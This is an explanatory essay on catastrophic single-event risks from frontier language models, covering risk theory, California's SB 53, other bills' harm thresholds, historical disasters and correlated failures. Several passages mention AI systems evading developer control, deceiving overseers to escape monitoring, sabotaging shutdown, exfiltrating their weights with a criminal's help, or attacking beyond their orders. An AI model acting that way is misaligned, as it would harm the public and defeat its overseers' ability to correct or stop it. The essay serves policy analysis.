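# Single-event catastrophic risks from frontier language models, and the arguments for treating them separately

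## What counts as a rare, severe failure of a language model

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text, code or commands to other software on request. Much of the harm that people trace to these models comes from small incidents, such as a scam email, a wrong medical answer or an unfair hiring recommendation. A smaller group of possible failures could kill many people or cause billions of dollars in damage in one event. The usual examples are help with a biological weapon, an attack on essential computer systems, and an AI agent acting outside its developer's control. The companies that build the most capable models and several legislatures have separate rules for this group, though researchers disagree about which failures belong in it and how much extra attention they deserve.

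Suppose criminals use a language model to write convincing messages and carry out one million frauds of 1,000 dollars each in a year. In another case, attackers use a model to plan a single attack on a payment network. Each case costs the country 1 billion dollars that year. The frauds are a *diffuse harm*, because many people bear it and no single incident accounts for most of it. The attack is harm from one identifiable incident, which is called a *discrete catastrophe* when the harm is very large.

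One reason to treat the frauds and the attack differently is that the frauds happen often enough to measure. A bank that counts 80,000 of them in January can change its checks in February and count again in March. The attack provides no such data until the loss has occurred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats severe harms separately because a developer cannot wait to see them happen before deciding how to prevent them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends quick response and containment for harms that occur often and spread fast, and tests and limits before a model's release for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse.

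The two kinds of harm also differ when the large one is uncertain. Suppose that instead of a yearly attack there is a 1-in-50 chance each year of an event that costs 50 billion dollars. *Expected harm* is the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so the event's expected harm is 50 billion × 0.02, or 1 billion dollars a year, the same as for the frauds. But if 100 million people each face an independent 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars to fraud, the yearly total will almost always be within a few million dollars of 1 billion, while the rare event costs nothing in most years and 50 billion dollars in a bad one. There is an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) that a decade passes without the event, and a regulator who judged the danger by those ten years would badly underestimate it. The fraud total is steady because the losses are independent. If a single flaw let one gang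 empty every account on the same day, fraud could also cause a rare, very large loss.

Risk analysts faced this problem long before language models. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a frequent, mildly damaging one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk as a list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage it does. An analyst sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards to get a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For the frauds, the curve stays close to 1 until it nears 1 billion dollars and then drops almost to zero. For the rare event, it stays at 0.02 up to 50 billion.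 Both curves have the same average, and Kaplan and Garrick argued that the average leaves out what a decision-maker most needs to see. The curves prove that the two harms differ, but it takes further argument to show that the rare one deserves more money.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Some laws instead set a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly as a first filter because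 it is easy to measure. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability alone, and also includes the agents and robots that developers build on top of a model.

A *failure mode* is a describable way in which a model, its use or its misuse leads to harm, such as a model giving a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent. An *incident* is something that has happened. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Chatbot fraud is one failure mode with many incidents, while the nerve-agent case could be well understood, down to the individual steps, without any recorded incidents. Much of the debate about rare, severe failures concerns failure modes that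 have no recorded incidents, so the evidence consists of tests, expert estimates and analogies more often than accident reports.

*Severity* is the size of a harm, which analysts usually state in deaths, injuries or money. Koessler and colleagues note that analysts can also state it as an event, such as a terrorist group's acquisition of a biological weapon. An acquisition is easier to picture than a death toll, but it doesn't specify how large the harm is, because the weapon harms nobody until someone releases it, and the toll after that could vary enormously.

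People use *probability* to mean either frequency, the share of repeated trials that turn out a certain way, or a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick use the word only for the second and define it with a lottery. Suppose a person draws one coupon blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence that person has that the number will be 632 or lower. The same person can have that degree of confidence about an event that will happen once or never. On this reading, a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is a statement about what someone knows, and two people with different information can reasonably give different figures.

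*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines *risk* in its glossary as the combination of probability and severity. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from *hazard*, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Similarly, a model with extensive knowledge of virology is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it and what safeguards are in place.

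*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. Its size depends heavily on what "already exists" includes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. It compares the risk from these models with the risk from closed models and from older tools such as web search. It reviews research on seven kinds of misuse and finds that most of it did not clearly measure the added risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a different baseline. It first estimates every factor in an attack scenario on the assumption that attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then estimates how much risk there is when they use AI fully. A model may therefore seem to add little risk when compared with closed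 models, but much more when compared with a world without AI.

Companies have not settled on one baseline either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the practices of the Forum's own members. At the time, Anthropic measured initial, pre-safeguard risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a new model with the tools and information currently available. If ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of some attack by a tenth of a percentage point, the tenth adds only a tenth of a point relative to its predecessor but a full point relative to the starting year. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep".

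*Uplift* is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people perform a task with the model and with, say, internet search alone. Uplift contributes to marginal risk, but a model could double a student's score on a laboratory planning exercise and barely change the chance of an attack if hardly anyone wants to carry one out or if the materials remain hard to get.

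### Misuse, accident and autonomous action

In *misuse*, a person uses the model to do harm, against the developer's wishes. In an *accident*, nobody intends harm, but the model makes an error in a task someone gave it. In *autonomous action*, a model running as an *agent* takes harmful steps that neither its user nor its developer asked for. An agent carries out many steps with software tools and little human oversight.

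The division is close to the one that Shah and colleagues use at Google DeepMind. They ask which party, if any, has bad intent, because the remedy depends on the answer. A developer guards against hostile users by restricting access to dangerous abilities and watching for suspicious requests. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, helps against error. For misalignment, which they define as the system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend, they propose better oversight during training and, as a second defence, security measures that treat the model like an untrusted employee. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even a bias the model learned in training. Misalignment in their sense is therefore wider than autonomous action, and includes a model giving a confident false answer when it has the information to answer correctly.

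As an example of an accident, Shah and colleagues describe an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They expect severe harm from such mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, since standard engineering practice has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That seems right for most present uses, but it is less reassuring where operators give a model control of something with extreme stakes. Avoiding such deployments is one of the precautions they list.

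Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, putting unreliable answers and loss of control together under "malfunctions", a category that covers both accidents and autonomous action. Both groups of researchers also have another category for harms from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, such as effects on the labour market. Most of these harms build up gradually and have no single incident behind them, so they fit poorly in the class of discrete catastrophes, however large they grow.

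Real cases can also mix the types. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers. A simpler example would be a user ordering an agent to break into one company and the agent going on to attack three others. This matters in practice because a safeguard against the user may do nothing about the agent. Company rules mostly address misuse. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with aviation, where safety work concentrates on unintentional failure. The areas where it finds its members converging are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, with no separate category for plain accidents.

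### From company frameworks to state laws

The rules for severe failures rely on two kinds of limit. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards or restrictions. Company frameworks use this kind most, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A *risk threshold* limits the danger itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

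Companies wrote the first of these rules themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls Anthropic the first company to publish such a framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a primer by METR, a research organisation, followed in late 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Most of these promises were voluntary, and companies could rewrite them. Anthropic introduced a third version of its policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Legislators also began to put parts of the frameworks into law. California passed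 its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The paper also reports that some previously hypothetical risks are now documented: models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

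Deciding whether a failure belongs under rules for catastrophic failures takes several steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first step is to set a severity threshold, the number of deaths or dollars lost in one event above which the event is catastrophic. The second is to check whether the harm comes from a single event or is the sum of many small ones. The third is to estimate how probable each candidate failure is. How much weight to give a small chance of a very large loss is a separate and partly moral judgment, which must be made before anyone can set the limit a developer must not cross.

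## How much harm in one event counts as catastrophic

Several American laws and bills set the threshold for a single catastrophic event at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California adopted those figures in September 2025, and legislators in New York and Washington have since reused them. OpenAI's threshold is far higher, and the European Union's rules for advanced models contain no figure. Much of the public argument has been about the figures, but the wording around them often has more effect on which events count.

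### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, has the full text. A "catastrophic risk" in the Act is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

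- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The 50 people can be any mix of dead and seriously injured, so an attack that kills nobody and seriously injures 51 people meets the test. Summaries often shorten this to "50 deaths", which makes the law sound much narrower than it is. The Act does not define serious injury.

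An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at 100 people and the same 1 billion dollars, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing. By September the threshold was 50 people. Most of the other late changes weakened the bill. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists them, including the removal of an independent audit requirement, a cut in the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million, and several new exemptions, which the committee attributes to opponents' concerns.

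Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 makes less difference than it seems to when the possible death toll is very uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks that a weapon release could kill anywhere from 1 to 1 million people and gives the same probability to each factor of ten (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). The probability of more than 50 deaths is then about 72 percent, and the probability of more than 100 is 67 percent. Even for a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the probability is 50 percent. The choice between 50 and 100 matters more for events with a narrower range of possible deaths, such as an explosion at a single chemical plant.

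The 1 billion dollars refers to property, which the Act defines as "tangible or intangible property". Intangible property plausibly includes data and trade secrets. A fall in a company's share price does not count, because a separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. It is less clear whether lost sales count when a factory stands idle for a week because its computers are down, since nothing has been stolen and the machines still work. The legislature replaced the broader phrase "rights in money or property", which was in the July draft.

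The enacted text also cut "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft, which had covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an AI agent steals 2,000 dollars from each of a million bank customers over six months, for a total of 2 billion dollars. A prosecutor could easily have called the thefts one scheme under the July draft, but would have to argue that they are one incident under the enacted text.

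A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, another phrase that the Act leaves undefined. The Act partly clarifies the phrase by excluding information that a model produces if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models to which frontier models belong). The baseline for marginal risk is therefore what people can find without foundation models, so a developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to a competitor's model. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles scattered public facts into a working procedure that may not itself be public.

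Two more exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The list of acts probably excludes more events than either figure does. The July draft counted a cyberattack if the model could "conduct or assist in" it. The enacted version counts one only when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital network, write the attack code and time the attack, but a gang member reviews each step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition even if it causes a billion-dollar loss. Similar help with a nerve agent would still count. The list also leaves out most ordinary accidents. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a grid-control agent that overloads a power line because nobody told it about needed maintenance.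 That agent has committed none of the listed crimes and has not escaped anyone's control.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must assess and disclose, but the law does not forbid the release of a model that poses such a risk. A developer with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follow that framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Developers must also report some incidents to the state that involve less harm than the definition requires. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, is a "critical safety incident" if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and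 shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act also requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including the computing threshold for a frontier model. The review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and 1 billion dollars, so inflation will slowly lower the financial threshold in real terms unless the legislature changes it.

### Other lines, from 500 million dollars to hundreds of billions

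California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, had a lower financial threshold and much stronger consequences, since developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The cyberattack provision covered models that only gave precise instructions for an attack, and it expressly included a series of attacks. The bill did not define "mass casualties." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.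 His objection was to the bill's evidence and design, and it would apply equally to a threshold of 500 million or 5 billion dollars.

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Later amendments changed this to match California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion in property damage. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the three state laws as closely related. It explains a federal bill that would displace parts of all three.

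The EU's AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the Union market, through a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The last of these, which includes large campaigns to mislead voters, has no counterpart in SB 53's list. The code sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for any of the four, and the harm doesn't have to occur in a single incident. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. This avoids the odd results of a fixed cut-off, but two companies can assess the same danger differently without either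 breaking a numerical rule.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is more than a hundred times California's. The Frontier Model Forum's figure, tens of billions of dollars, falls between them. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies of every kind, gives its highest fatality rating only to events with more than 1,000 deaths. A cyberattack that an AI agent carried out alone and that caused 5 billion dollars in damage would be catastrophic under California's definition but well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI cannot rely on its own definition alone, because SB 53 requires it to describe how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic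 risk under the state's definition.

Dividing the dollar amount in each definition by its number of people gives a rough check on whether the two are consistent. California's definition comes to 20 million dollars per person, fairly close to the figure of about 13 million that American transport regulators use as the value of preventing one death. But California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, which makes its dollar amount look somewhat high. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion dollars, its definition comes to 100 million dollars per person. An economic disaster therefore has to be much larger, relative to a deadly one, to meet OpenAI's definition.

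### When a government may stop a model

The threshold for what a company must report can be fairly low, since a mistaken report does little harm. Members of Congress have proposed similar thresholds for when the government may suspend a model, which is a more drastic step.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, takes its thresholds of 50 people and 1 billion dollars, and its single-incident requirement, from California. It also excludes loss of equity value. Its list of acts is wider than California's, adding help with a "cyber weapon" to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack by humans who get a model to build their malware could therefore meet the definition. The model's help does not have to be expert-level, but it must not be publicly available.

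Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

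The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because a catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm, and that chance can be present for years while the harm itself stays remote. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary act as soon as a model posed a material risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, supports the bill but reads it more narrowly. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A court would probably have to settle which reading is right.

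The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds, and some of its triggers don't depend on the amount of harm. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill aims to make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that this term includes unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars in economic damage. The term also includes events with no minimum harm, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

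A low figure is easier to apply here than in a law about future risk, because officials can count deaths and losses that have already occurred. But the harm has to come first, unless one of the loss-of-control triggers applies, and those triggers also have a significant gap. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not qualify, because the bill covers only events outside structured testing and the agents were in a test.

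### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the main provision would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

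The figures drew immediate criticism. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* called the standard high and pointed out that a company subject to the rules had written them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

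Anthropic's replies defended the bill as a whole. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", along with mandatory testing, disclosure and independent evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes another statement, in which the company calls the proposals "sensible policies" and says it had been advocating them since June.

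TechSpot's joke applies to any fixed threshold, including the identical one in the FRONTIER Act, so the threshold can't be why Bullock considers Anthropic's draft weaker. The differences in procedure and scope are more important. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer can challenge the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge agrees to stop it, which protects a company from a hasty or political order but delays action in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act covers all four established kinds of mass-casualty weapon, while press reports of Anthropic's draft mention only biological ones. Both bills restrict other agencies, but the FRONTIER Act does so only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had a recent reason to care about restricting other agencies. The News reports that federal export controls had forced it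 to withdraw two models from 12 June until 1 July.

The severity threshold also has little effect if nobody can show that a catastrophe is near. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, observes that none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. An official seeking a suspension would therefore have to use tests and forecasts to convince a judge that harm was imminent on a scale no model had yet caused.

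Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different trigger on 30 November. InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says his outline would let the government block a model's training or use when its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Evaluators can test for a capability today, but they would have to predict a death toll. Amodei also asked for federal rules that states could exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Some critics thought his proposal was too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", which would not require a threshold for the severity of harm.

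None of these bills had become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

### Three past disasters under each definition

Three past disasters, none involving a frontier model, can show how these definitions work in practice. On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and about 5,500 sought treatment. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. A White House assessment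 put the damage at more than $10 billion. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

The table assumes that a frontier model gave Aum's chemists expert help they could not have found elsewhere, wrote NotPetya's code for human officers who directed the attack, and wrote the faulty CrowdStrike update, which engineers then approved. It applies each definition's severity line and list of covered acts, but leaves aside whether officials could have shown beforehand that the harm was imminent.

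| Definition | Severity line | Tokyo sarin attack | NotPetya | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted; New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, because of the injured | No, because humans directed it | No, not a listed act |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in rights in money or property | Depends on "serious injury" | Yes | No, not a listed act |
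| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks | Probably | Yes, if enough of the damage came from critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Yes, as help with a cyber weapon | No, not a listed act |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damages | No, the weapon was chemical | Probably, as a cyberattack | No, not a listed act |
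| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct | No, humans intended the harm | No, humans intended the harm | Possibly, as unintended conduct |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Yes, a named risk | Yes, a named risk | Not among the four named risks |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No | No |
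| UK National Risk Register, top level for deaths | More than 1,000 deaths | No | No | No |

The Kill Switch Act has the lowest thresholds but does not cover the two deliberate attacks, because it addresses AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. It is also the only definition in the table with a reasonable chance of covering the CrowdStrike outage. NotPetya would meet California's definition if an AI agent had chosen the targets and launched the attack without supervision, even though the damage would be the same.

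The sarin attack shows how much can depend on how "injury" is defined. A commonly cited hospital tally lists 17 patients as critical, 37 as severely ill and 984 as moderately ill with vision problems. Adding the 14 dead to the critical and severe cases gives between 54 and 68 people, depending on how many of the dead were already counted as critical. That puts the attack just above California's enacted threshold and well below the 100 people in the July draft. Counting the moderate cases as serious injuries too would put it far above both. Most of the other patients had mild symptoms or none, so counting everyone who went to hospital would greatly exaggerate the toll.

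Whether the two computer failures qualify depends largely on what counts as "property". NotPetya scrambled data and left many machines unusable until their owners rebuilt the systems, and the drug company Merck alone claimed about 1.4 billion dollars under its property insurance. A court could reasonably treat that destruction as damage to property. The CrowdStrike update destroyed very little, and most of the computers worked again once someone had removed the faulty file. The losses came mainly from cancelled flights and lost working time, which clearly fit the Kill Switch Act's "economic damage". Under a property test, the outage might not reach 1 billion dollars even though it cost several times that much. Insurers and their customers can settle by contract whether lost business counts, but SB 53 leaves the question to the courts.

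A court would probably treat the attacks on the five subway trains as one incident, since a single group carried them out on one morning under one plan. Aum had also released sarin in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, killing eight people. The July draft's phrase "course of conduct" could have allowed the victims of both attacks to be counted together, while the enacted text seems to keep them separate. NotPetya is harder to classify because the attackers released one program that hit thousands of organisations in many countries. The damage is ten times California's financial threshold if the release counts as one incident, but perhaps only Merck's loss exceeds the threshold if each company's infection counts separately.

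## How to tell a single catastrophe from a diffuse harm

To tell whether the NotPetya cyberattack was one incident or several thousand, an analyst has to look at how the harm came about, because the damage figures don't show this. Five properties help: how much of the harm comes from one incident, how fast it happens relative to any response, whether people can reverse it, whether smaller failures give warning, and whether many failures share a cause. By all five, a nerve agent attack is a single catastrophe and a year of scam emails is a diffuse harm, but the properties often conflict in less obvious cases.

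### Concentration, speed, reversibility and warning

An analyst can measure how concentrated a harm is by removing the largest incident from the total over some period and seeing how much is left. With a million 1,000-dollar frauds, 99.9999 percent of the loss is left, but nothing is left if a single attack on a payment network caused all of it. The result depends on what counts as an incident. If each company's NotPetya infection was a separate incident, removing Merck's 1.4 billion dollars still leaves about 86 percent of the damage. A sensible rule is to count as one incident all the harm that a single intervention could have stopped. NotPetya was then one incident, because a decision not to release it would have spared every victim. No single arrest or patch would prevent a million frauds, unless one gang or one software flaw was behind most of them.

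The speed of a harm matters only relative to how quickly people can respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after only 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed. COVID-19 took months to spread around the world, which was still faster than the response, because the first vaccines took about a year.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a *low-stakes* situation combines speed with the size of each mistake. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In his notation, ρ is a limit on the harm one decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake, so ρ*k* is the most damage the system can do in that time.

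If a chatbot's wrong answer costs at most 100 dollars and the developer can retrain the chatbot after 10,000 answers, the total harm is at most ρ*k*, or 1 million dollars. If correction takes a billion answers, the limit rises to 100 billion dollars, even though no single answer is more dangerous than before. An agent that can shut down a payment network has a very high ρ, so one bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

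In a low-stakes setting, Christiano's target is for the system to do worse than a well-behaved one by at most some multiple of ρ*k*√*T* over *T* decisions. As the system keeps learning, the average shortfall this allows per decision falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in decisions. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple (convex) training problems, but for neural networks Christiano only argues that something similar is reasonable to expect. A falling average makes trial and error suitable for a stream of small mistakes, but it doesn't help if the first mistake destroys everything at stake.

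Reversibility is hard to apply as a test because diffuse harms also include irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient who followed a chatbot's advice. A more useful test is whether people can still prevent further losses after the first ones. A developer can correct the chatbot and prevent most of the later deaths, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release.

Smaller failures give useful warning only if somebody notices them and understands the cause. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto, police at first suspected a local man who had called for help. Before a financial crisis, small failures may not look like warnings. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes how banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules.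 Borrowing worked until reserves across the system fell below a tipping point. She recommends stress tests, in which regulators calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, because they can reveal fragility that past failures do not.

Diffuse harms can be hard to learn from as well. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who reads only one will find nothing wrong, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. If the person becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated. Researchers also have to choose an outcome,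 a baseline and a period before they can measure any change.

The example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues don't claim that repeated use is generally harmful. But it does show that a bank's fraud count is unusually good data for a diffuse harm. Some diffuse harms provide almost as little usable data as a catastrophe that has never happened.

### One million failures, together or apart

Correlation matters especially with language models because so many customers use the same few. Suppose a million firms each run a copy of one model to schedule deliveries, and each copy has a 0.001 probability of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically differs from that average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. There will be between 900 and 1,100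 failures in nearly every year.

Now suppose that the copies have no separate faults but share one defect, and that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that something triggers it in all of them. The expected number of failures per year is still 1,000, but no copies fail in 999 years out of 1,000, and all one million fail in the remaining year. The standard deviation is about 31,600. There is a 90 percent chance that a century passes without a failure.

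At 10,000 dollars per failure, the independent failures cost about 10 million dollars a year, while the shared defect costs 10 billion dollars at once. The real difference is probably larger, because a failure tends to cost more when others happen at the same time. A firm whose system breaks down on an ordinary day can hire a competitor's lorries. If every firm's system breaks down on the same day, few working lorries are left to hire, and hospitals and shops may run short of supplies. The shared defect may therefore have a higher expected harm, even though the expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

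Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but a very small amount is enough to matter. For *n* deployments that each fail with probability *p*, where every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

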